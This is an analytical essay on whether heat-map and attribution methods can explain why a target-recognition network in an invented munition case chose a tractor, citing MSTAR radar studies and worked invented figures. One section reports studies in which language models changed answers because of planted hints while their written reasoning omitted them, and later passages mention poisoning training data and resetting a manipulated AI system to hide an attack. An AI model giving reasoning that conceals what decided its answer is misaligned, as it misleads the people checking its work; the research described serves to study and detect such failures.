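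On three sets of photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random choice, and often worse, at finding the pixels that carry information. They were also no better than an edge filter. Gradient maps had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can depend on the weights and still find these pixels poorly. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the photograph, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps and VarGrad takes their variance. Averaging the maps without squaring them, as the original SmoothGrad does, was no better than using a single map.

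ROAR has its own weaknesses as evidence about a weapon, because it tests newly trained networks rather than the one that fired. If the army's network relied on ploughed earth, a new one trained without those pixels might learn to use tyre marks or hedges instead and keep its accuracy. The test would then understate how much the earth had mattered to the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant information, and they try to detect the redundancy by testing at several levels of deletion.

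The test also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers attributed part of Grad-CAM's lead to its smooth maps, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, its result rose to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Grad-CAM may therefore do well on this test partly because its maps are coarse, which would make it harder to separate a small tractor from the soil beneath it.

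### How the choice of replacement moves the blame

Deletion tests need a baseline, just as many of the explanation methods do. The invented Shapley calculation for the tractor used black paint and gave the background the largest share of the score. Suppose the investigator now fills the removed parts with ordinary field, taken from other photographs of the same ploughed farmland. The network, the photograph and the method stay the same. The invented scores for "gun" become:

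| Visible parts | Rest painted black | Rest filled with field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Vehicle | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Background | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shadow | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle and background | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Background and shadow | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Over the six possible orders, the vehicle now adds 0.45 twice, 0.46 twice, 0.44 once and 0.49 once, an average of 0.458. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

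| Part | Share with black | Share with field |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.362 | 0.458 |
| Background | 0.462 | 0.098 |
| Shadow | 0.087 | 0.053 |
| Total | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The background's share of the total has fallen from about half to 16 per cent, and the vehicle's has risen from 40 per cent to 75 per cent. An investigator would start by looking at the maker's training photographs after seeing the first result, but would look for something unusual about the tractor after seeing the second.

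Both calculations are correct, but they measure what each part adds against different baselines, blackness in the black version and more farmland in the field version. An empty field already scores 0.30 because it contains the ploughed earth that the network associates with guns. Replacing the real background with another ploughed field leaves most of that evidence in place, so the background appears to matter little. Picard and colleagues describe the same problem with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A program that fills gaps with plausible scenery will replace snow with snow, so the test won't reveal that the network depends on snow.

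Whether the filling is black or a patch of field, replacing any single part brings the score below the threshold of 0.85, so each part remains a but-for cause of the strike within the limits of the test. But the margins are very different. When the background is replaced, the score is 0.40 with black and 0.82 with field, and a slightly different patch of field might have kept it above the threshold.

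An investigator can't avoid this problem by omitting the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a model outputs the same nonzero number $c$ for every input. No input has any effect, so each should get an attribution of zero. But if the attributions must add up to the model's full output, they must add up to $c$, which is impossible if they are all zero. Any method that divides a score among the inputs is therefore dividing the difference between the score for the real image and some baseline score, and its report should state what that baseline is.

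The baseline also affects which methods score well in tests. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 by deletion, using 11 baselines that included black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline, as it did on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and processes them together. Picard and colleagues also proved that the best method depends on the baseline for a simple linear model. Occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input score best when zeros replace the deleted pixels. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad score best when the test adds uniform noise.

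The reverse test, insertion, starts with only the baseline and adds pixels in order of importance, most important first. Its rankings were steadier, but on average 80 per cent of a method's insertion score came from images far from anything the network had trained on. The network also confidently assigned classes to most of the supposedly empty images. Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate "empty" image for each network that brings the numbers entering its last layer close to zero. These images varied greatly between networks, so an image that looks blank to a person can't serve as a neutral background for every classifier.

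### Tests on newer networks

Many of the best-known tests date from 2018 and used convolutional networks. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier attribution method that was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Each type of method makes assumptions about how a network is built, and these may not hold for a different design. Methods that work only by covering parts of the image and reading the scores carry over most easily, but they need the most computing.

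*HiLRP* also examined Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure that checks whether the output drops more when the removed pixels had been rated more important. Its results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where the measure was defined. The paper promotes its own method, so its findings about competing methods need independent confirmation. But its finding about the measure would be a problem for anyone who relied on that measure to prove faithfulness, including the inventors of a new method.

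*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) reports a clearer ranking. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches and set them to zero one by one, first in order from most to least important, then in reverse. They measured the area under the performance curve for each order and subtracted the first area from the second, so a higher score means the method better separated important from unimportant patches. On ImageNet, the four methods scored 0.27, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.38. On a task with two classes of object, the lowest and highest scores were 0.15 and 0.46. The researchers' own method, BiCAM, came first on all three image sets, and the differences were statistically significant.

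These results are evidence that some maps contain real information about newer networks, but they don't give the probability that a map of one photograph is correct. The test also used only one replacement value, zero. Given Picard and colleagues' results, an investigator would want to see the ranking hold with other values.

### Agreement with experts

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, which produce heat maps, on ten conditions that doctors diagnose from chest X-rays. All seven were worse than radiologists at locating the signs of disease. The gap between radiologists and Grad-CAM, one of the seven, was largest for signs that were small or had complex shapes. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the team suspected the cause was the resolution of the maps, which were typically 14 by 14 cells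 stretched over an image 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covers about 143 pixels in each direction.

This benchmark measures agreement with experts, which is different from faithfulness. If a network diagnosed a collapsed lung from a drainage tube already inserted to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against a radiologist's drawing of the lung, while an unfaithful map that happened to highlight the lung would score well. A low score may therefore reflect a fault in the map, the network or both. In the tractor case, a panel of artillery officers could mark where a gun's barrel and turret would be, but their drawing would show what the network should have used rather than what it did use.

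User studies don't settle how often explanations misdescribe the network either. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues gave 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop and asked them, among other things, to estimate an image classifier's accuracy. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM helped people most in judging the classifier, while Guided Backprop scored best on mathematical measures of properties such as faithfulness and robustness. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backprop's maps are almost insensitive to the network's weights. A good score on such measures is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the network correctly, unless the method has also passed a randomisation test.

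### Agreement between methods

With no right answer available, an investigator may run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output and 21 had often seen them disagree. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement into six measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$, both place in their top $k$:

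$$\text{agreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

For the two tractor calculations, agreement on the top two parts is 1, because both lists contain the vehicle and the background. Agreement on the top part alone is 0. A report that gave only the first figure would leave out the disagreement that matters most to the inquiry.

For a ResNet-18 image classifier, LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both work on single pixels, was 0.001. On news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite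 method, or said they had no way to decide.

Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong, because the methods answer different questions. Agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, because LIME and the Shapley method both hide and show patches and can share a misleading baseline. In the miniature tractor example, they agreed closely, and both would have pointed the investigator towards the background because both hid patches with black paint. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of training. An investigator would expect the methods to agree on a model trained that way, and so could learn little from their agreement.

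### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline score. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

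A pixel can have the same attribution in two networks that respond differently to a small change in its brightness. Suppose each network has a single input pixel, with a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, where the score is also 0. In network A, the score rises steadily and reaches 0.4 at a brightness of 0.8. In network B, the score rises to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.7 and then falls, passing 0.4 at 0.8. Because the method satisfies completeness, it must give the pixel an attribution of 0.4 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the score in A and lower it in B. An investigator who has only the attribution can't tell which network they are examining.

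The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the real input, for example that it ignores a feature or that it responds to it. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of catching the second kind of model, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly clearing the first kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

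A rule that is guaranteed to catch 90 per cent of the networks that depend on a feature can be guaranteed to clear at most 10 per cent of those that do not. Flagging 90 per cent of networks at random would achieve the same.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the baseline extends beyond the small range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The second is that the set of models the user considers possible includes functions made of straight pieces joined together, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. One could object to the second assumption because the guarantee has to hold for the worst network in the set, while the army's network is a single network trained on real photographs. Networks trained this way might behave better than the theorem's counterexamples.

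Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. They found the true answers by changing the input and running the network. On three sets of small images, integrated gradients, a Shapley method, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were close to random guessing. On tables of data, where the models are often simpler, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about large parts of an image, such as a vehicle or a background. However, the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

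*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different conflict, which arises when features are correlated. Several models may then perform about equally well while relying on different features, as one gun classifier might rely on tracks and another on ploughed earth. No single complete ranking of the features can be faithful to all of those models. This is less of a problem for an investigator who has the exact weights, because they need a ranking for only that network. If the maker could supply only a retrained copy, a perfectly faithful explanation of the copy might still be wrong about the network that chose the target.

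### Narrow questions that have an answer

Defenders of these tools can point out that some methods have tested better than others. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed chance in ROAR. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is always right about sensitivity to small enough changes. An investigator is better off choosing a method that suits the question than choosing the most attractive picture.

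Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, they give a test of whether changing one input by up to $\delta$ ever moves the output by at least $\varepsilon$. It never raises a false alarm, and after $n$ runs its chance of detecting a real effect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

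With $L = 1$, a 5 per cent change in the input and a 1 per cent change in the output, five runs give a detection rate of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can manage that many, but not the number needed for every pixel in a photograph.

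The background's measured effect on the tractor's score depends on what replaces it. In the invented numbers, the score falls by 0.51 if the replacement is black, by 0.31 if it is a tarmac road and by 0.09 if it is another ploughed field. The investigator can find out whether the munition would have attacked this tractor on tarmac by running the network, without dividing the score among the parts. The score on tarmac is 0.60, below the threshold of 0.85, so the munition would not have attacked.

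If someone pastes the tractor onto a road, the network may react to the pasted edges or to a shadow that falls the wrong way. The investigator could check for this by using several roads and several compositing methods, or by photographing a similar tractor on a real road from the same height. If the score stayed near 0.60 in all of these images, that would be far stronger evidence than a heat map with a bright patch of soil.

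### Reasons written by language models

Some targeting software now includes language models that can write explanations in ordinary sentences. If a language model receives only the classifier's label and score, any reason it gives about tracks or a barrel is a guess. If the language model itself recommends the target, its written reasoning may be part of how it reached the answer, but the text can still omit the factors that decided it.

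In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In most of these cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

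In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, without giving hints. They looked for cases where a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions and argued for each. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did poorly in one study and almost perfectly in the other because the studies looked for different failures. The percentages do not apply to a weapon, because all of these models now have successors and neither study involved choosing military targets.

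The method carries over to target choices. Suppose a language model recommended the tractor after reading an intelligence report about guns in the area, but its written reasons mentioned only the vehicle's shape. The investigator could delete the report from the input and run the model again, several times if its answers varied. If the recommendation disappeared, the report had influenced it, even though the written reasons left it out.

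## Have explanation methods found real defects in target-recognition networks?

The best evidence for explanation methods comes from studies of radar images of military vehicles. Researchers have used the methods to measure a defect in networks that scored almost perfectly in tests.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects into one detailed image, and it works at night and through cloud. A vehicle's metal surfaces look bright, and the area behind it, which the beam can't reach, looks dark. The surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter, looks like grey speckle. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person can't tell vehicles apart in these images. So someone glancing through the training pictures would probably not notice anything odd about the ground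 either.

The usual test for such networks is MSTAR, a public set of radar images that Sandia National Laboratories collected in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, mostly tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but also the 2S1 self-propelled gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. Researchers normally train a network on images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees, and the best networks now score about 99 per cent. Every scene is flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and wetness of the grass can change how it reflects radar. These background reflections, called clutter, differ between classes but look much the same in each class's training and test images. A network can therefore score well by learning to recognise the grass instead of the vehicle.

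Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. Radar echoes can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the clutter may contain real information about the vehicle. But accuracy was only slightly higher, at 75 per cent, when Shaya used a smaller black square and left more of the nearby ground visible, so the information the network used was spread across the grass.

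### Measuring how much the grass counted

Li and colleagues used Shapley values to divide each network's score among the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, with random noise as the baseline. They took the outlines of the three regions from an existing set of masks, which its makers had drawn with 3D models of the vehicles. The score was the raw number for the correct class. Because a region can count against the right answer, some Shapley values were negative, so Li and colleagues divided each value by the sum of the absolute values:

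$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

They did this for eight networks, with between 0.3 million and 28 million weights, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

Li and colleagues also tested one explanation for the result. In the training images, the BTR-70 personnel carrier was on average about three times as bright as its clutter, while the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun was about seven times as bright. The test images had nearly the same ratios, so a network could use the brightness of the clutter as a clue to the class. They removed this clue by brightening or darkening the clutter in each image so that the ratio fell at random within the same narrow range for every class. The last two columns show the results after this change.

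| Network | Clutter share | Vehicle share | Test accuracy | Clutter share, brightness evened out | Test accuracy, brightness evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 95.7% | 7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 97.2% | 11% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 92.8% | 24% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 93.1% | 24% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 95.8% | 23% | 90.8% |
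| ResNet34 | 39% | 35% | 95.8% | 37% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% | 36% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 98.2% | 45% | 95.2% |

In four of the eight networks, the clutter originally had a larger share than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the largest clutter share and the highest test accuracy, so choosing a network by test accuracy would have meant choosing the one that depended most on clutter. For four of the ten vehicles, A-ConvNet's vehicle region had a negative value, which means that replacing the vehicle with noise tended to help the network answer correctly.

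Evening out the brightness cut A-ConvNet's clutter share from 36 to 7 per cent, so brightness was its main background clue. ConvNeXt-Tiny's share fell by only about four percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that larger networks memorise the texture of the grass, which the change left intact. This is plausible, but their largest networks also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, so size was not the only difference.

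Test accuracy fell for all eight networks, by between 3 and 15 percentage points. Part of this may be because the networks lost a shortcut. Li and colleagues also note that the altered training backgrounds no longer matched those in the test set, so the fall does not measure how much the networks had gained from brightness alone.

### What attribution added

Belloni and colleagues had already found much the same problem without Shapley values. They blacked out parts of the MSTAR test images and counted how often a trained network still gave the right answer. It scored 98 per cent on whole images, 65 per cent with the shadow hidden, 33 per cent with the background clutter (grass) hidden and 27 per cent with the vehicle hidden.

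They did not retrain the network, so the black shapes may have caused some of the fall. Shaya avoided this problem by training a separate network on images that showed only a square around the vehicle, and it scored 98.5 per cent. The vehicle's image therefore contains nearly all the information a network needs, but training on whole images does not require a network to rely on it.

Shaya traces the discovery to work by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005, which showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. That was years before anyone published the saliency methods for deep networks, so the discovery did not come from attribution. Shaya also reports that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM heat maps to examine a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the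 ten vehicles. But by then people in the field already had good reason to look at the clutter.

Li and colleagues' result is harder to classify, because a Shapley calculation over three regions is itself a set of removal experiments. The averaging added a single number that could be compared across networks and followed during training. Such a number can also help to check a repair. For example, *IRASNet* (2024) describes a radar network trained to ignore clutter, and uses Shapley-based values to show that clutter contributed less to that network's decisions than to those of competing networks.

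Experiments that didn't use explanation methods have since found the same defect in newer data. ATRNet-STAR contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and its makers criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field. Shaya's network still scored 63 per cent on ATRNet-STAR with the vehicle removed, when guessing would score 2.5 per cent. When Shaya trained on simple scenes and tested on cluttered ones, accuracy was 23 per cent with whole images and 31 per cent with only the vehicle visible, so the background was causing errors in unfamiliar scenes. In the standard tests, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored about the same as Shaya's first network on whole images, but four to six points higher on background alone.

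Shaya also found a defect that no heat map had suggested. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognised those ten 9 per cent of the time and mislabelled 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30. According to Shaya, the network treated the steep viewing angle as evidence for the vehicles it had seen from that angle in training. If the maker in the invented tractor case had photographed guns from overhead but tractors only from the side, the viewing angle could have raised the score for "gun", and a heat map of the soil and the vehicle might not have revealed it.

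### Defects that nobody suspects

In a well-known success for explanation methods, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its training pictures showed wolves on snow and huskies on grass. Once LIME highlighted the snow, the problem was easy to see, because people already know that snow is not part of a wolf.

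In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations work as well when the user does not know what to look for. They planted a false clue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in training images of hands, knees and dogs. Networks trained on these images came to depend on the clue, and the researchers compared them with networks that did not. They tested four attribution methods, as well as TCAV and the ranking of training data with influence functions.

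When the user knew about the tag or the stripes, attribution maps and TCAV could confirm that the network depended on them. Neither detected the blur reliably, even when the user knew about it. To imitate a user who didn't know about the clue, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on images that did not contain it. They concluded that the methods would not alert such a user to the defect. Their results are slightly more favourable than that, because for three of the four attribution methods, maps from the tag-trained and sound networks scored only 0.32 to 0.42 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. But an investigator rarely has a sound version of the network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

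The investigator in the tractor case is better off in one respect, since the disputed photograph does contain the ploughed earth. But the map could raise a false alarm by highlighting the soil even if the network did not rely on it. On the dog pictures, integrated gradients marked the tag almost equally strongly whether or not the network relied on it. The map's similarity to one that marked only the tag was 0.79 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for networks that did not. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

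Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about possible false clues, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations made people less confident in the classifier, but not enough to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group gave a median rating below 3.

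*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a way to compare types of explanation on that task. The MSTAR case does not settle the disagreement, because researchers had suspected the clutter since 2004.

### From a tendency to one strike

A large background share over many images is evidence of a design defect that the maker could have found, but it does not show that the background caused a particular strike. Averages can also hide large differences between classes. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised the ZSU-234 in 99 per cent of images from the vehicle region alone, but its accuracy on the 2S1 gun fell from 97 to 4 per cent when they hid the clutter. Li and colleagues measured what contributed to the network's output for the correct class, whereas an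 investigator has to explain why the network chose a wrong one.

An invented test shows how far a tendency can take an inquiry. Suppose the investigator runs the network on images of several hundred tractors, first on ploughed earth and then on other ground. On ploughed earth, 12 per cent score above the threshold, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. If ploughed earth never saves a tractor that the network would otherwise misclassify, the proportion of the errors on ploughed earth that depend on the soil is

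$$\frac{0.12 - 0.03}{0.12} = 0.75$$

With no other information about one of those tractors, there is a 75 per cent chance that the network misclassified it because of the soil. The network would have misclassified the remaining quarter anyway, perhaps because an exhaust pipe looked like a barrel.

The investigator can go beyond the 75 per cent figure by testing the individual image. In the invented case, the tractor's score fell below the threshold on tarmac, so it was one of the errors that depended on the soil. That result alone would not prove a defect, because even a good classifier will have some images near the threshold that cross it when the background changes. The investigator needs results from many images to establish a defect, and the tractor's result to connect that defect to the death.

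A heat map can seem to explain an error before anyone has tested the explanation. In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a recogniser with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory that scored 99.2 per cent on MSTAR. Their maps highlighted the vehicle and its shadow when the network was right, and the background when it was wrong. In one example, the network labelled a BTR-70 as a BMP-2, with scores of 46 per cent for the wrong class and 39 per cent for the right one. The researchers attributed the error to background noise, but they showed only a few examples and did not report testing whether changing the background changed the label.

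### Recognisers that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, not on opaque models with explanations added afterwards. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues summarise one of her objections: the map explaining a correct classification may look reassuring, but a similar image that the network misclassifies can produce much the same map.

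Bauer and colleagues' own study, which applied nine attribution methods to six radar networks, gives some reason for caution. The maps were mostly brightest near the vehicle, but a method's measured faithfulness depended heavily on the network. Deconvolution looked faithful for only two networks, while feature ablation, which covers small patches in turn, looked faithful for all six. Some of this variation may come from the measure they used, Faithfulness Correlation, which *HiLRP* could not distinguish from noise. Their images came from SAMPLE, which may share MSTAR's background limitations, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020).

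Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, tried to build a radar target recogniser whose decisions people can interpret. At high frequencies, a vehicle's radar echo is approximately the sum of echoes from simple shapes, such as cylinders, edges and corners where three plates meet. Their method fits these shapes to each image and groups them into components, usually six. It then splits a deep network's internal values for the image into parts that match the components. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these parts, so a person can see how much each component contributed to the label.

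This did not reduce accuracy on MSTAR, where the method reached 99.96 per cent, equal to the best competitor in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On a set of six ship types, it scored 85 per cent, against 57 per cent for the next best method, although it recognised none of the general cargo ships. The main drawback is that fitting the shapes is slow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doing it in real time remains a challenge, which would matter for a munition that has to choose a target in flight.

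The method also leaves part of the decision unexplained. An investigator could see that a corner-shaped component had counted heavily towards "gun", but not how an ordinary deep network had produced the numbers behind that component. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same MSTAR grassland and report no test with the vehicle removed. Shaya's network reached 73 per cent from a thin frame of grass, so Wang's 99.96 per cent does not show that the recogniser was using the vehicle. The investigator would still have to cover the vehicle in the image and see whether the score fell.

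## Can an explanation tell a design defect from misuse or enemy deception?

Suppose the investigator in the invented tractor case has a heat map that is bright over the ploughed earth, and further tests confirm that the network responded to the soil. This is weak evidence of a design defect, because misuse or deception could easily have produced the same map.

Networks that do well in tests often depend on the background, as several did on the MSTAR radar images, so the network could respond to the soil in the misuse version too. An enemy could also make the background bright on the map by altering the ground around the tractor or planting photographs in the training set. Even a panel on the tractor's roof might do this if the map is so coarse that one cell covers both the roof and the soil beside it.

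### How little a heat map changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far the map should move the investigator's opinion. For a cause $C$ and a heat map $H$ with a bright background,

$$P(C \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'} P(H \mid C')\,P(C')}$$

$P(C)$ is the probability the investigator assigns to cause $C$ before seeing the map, and $P(H \mid C)$ is the probability of getting such a map if $C$ is the true cause. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation assumes for now that exactly one of the causes is true.

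| Cause | Before the map | Chance of a bright background | Product | After the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Misuse | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Deception | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 18% |

The map raises the probability of a defect by only five percentage points, because 0.6 is not much larger than 0.5. A more faithful method would not necessarily help. The investigator could be more confident that the network had responded to the soil, but many networks do that whatever the cause of the strike.

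Suppose the investigator also finds an unauthorised change to the threshold in the settings log. Such an entry would always appear in a misuse case and might appear by coincidence in 5 per cent of the others. Multiplying the products in the table by 0.05, 1 and 0.05 gives new probabilities of about 9 per cent for a defect, 88 per cent for misuse and 3 per cent for deception, a far larger change than the map produced.

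A map that was bright only on one small patch of the roof would be more informative. Such a pattern would be odd for a tractor, so deception would become more likely, and the investigator would know which piece of wreckage to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether heat maps reveal different kinds of fault. They sorted faults by where each one enters the system (the training data, the network's weights or the input at the time of use), created examples of each kind, and compared maps from 15 attribution methods. In one test they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds and was 97 per cent accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. The maps highlighted the background.

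The maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the right labels. The similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Maps could also look normal when the input was nothing like the training data. A network trained on everyday photographs and then shown small pictures of clothing sometimes produced maps that resembled those from a network trained on clothing, although the two networks' pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

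In the tractor case, wrong labels would be a flaw in the maker's data, while an input unlike anything in the training set might mean that the army used the munition outside its approved conditions. An investigator who judged by eye could miss both. Adebayo and colleagues studied only accidental faults, so their results do not show how heat maps behave when someone tries to mislead the network. They also found early signs that concept tests and rankings of training data might do better than heat maps.

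### Evidence that separates the causes

To detect misuse, the investigator compares the threshold, permitted area, time window and list of target classes that were in force with the approved ones. This requires no knowledge of the network, but the approval document must be clear about what users may change. If it let commanders choose any threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, choosing 0.85 was not misuse. The investigator should also compare the terrain and season in which the weapon was used with those in the test reports, since an officer can misuse a weapon without changing its settings.

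A fingerprint of the weights, usually a cryptographic hash, shows whether the army used the network that the maker had tested. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight does. A mismatch would point to an unapproved update, the wrong version or deliberate substitution. A match would show that nobody had altered the network since the test, but an enemy could still have planted photographs in the training data before the test.

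The timing of the fingerprint also matters. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020) describes how someone could manipulate an AI system to do harm and then reset it to disguise the attack. A hash that the munition transmitted at launch would reveal this, but a hash of the copy in the army's depot would not. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call for a more general version of this, model version attestation, which is a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without such a link, investigators have to assume that the network they are examining is the one that did the harm.

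With the right network, the investigator can run it again and change one factor at a time, such as the threshold, the ground or the roof. When the reruns cover many images, a standard statistical test can check that a difference in error rates is not just chance:

$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in two sets of $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate in the two sets combined. A value of $z$ above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to come from chance alone.

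Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, used this test to look for accidental weaknesses in a network that classifies satellite images. TrojAI was a programme on hidden manipulation of AI models, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The network's error rate for military facilities was very different between 8 and 9 in the morning than at other times ($z$ = −14.3). The researchers had tried hundreds of time windows and kept the most extreme result, which exaggerates the figure, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce one this large. A bigger problem is that the test shows the hour to be a cause only if the hour is unrelated to everything else, such as the part of the world in the picture. An investigator can mostly avoid this problem by photographing the same tractor on two kinds of ground.

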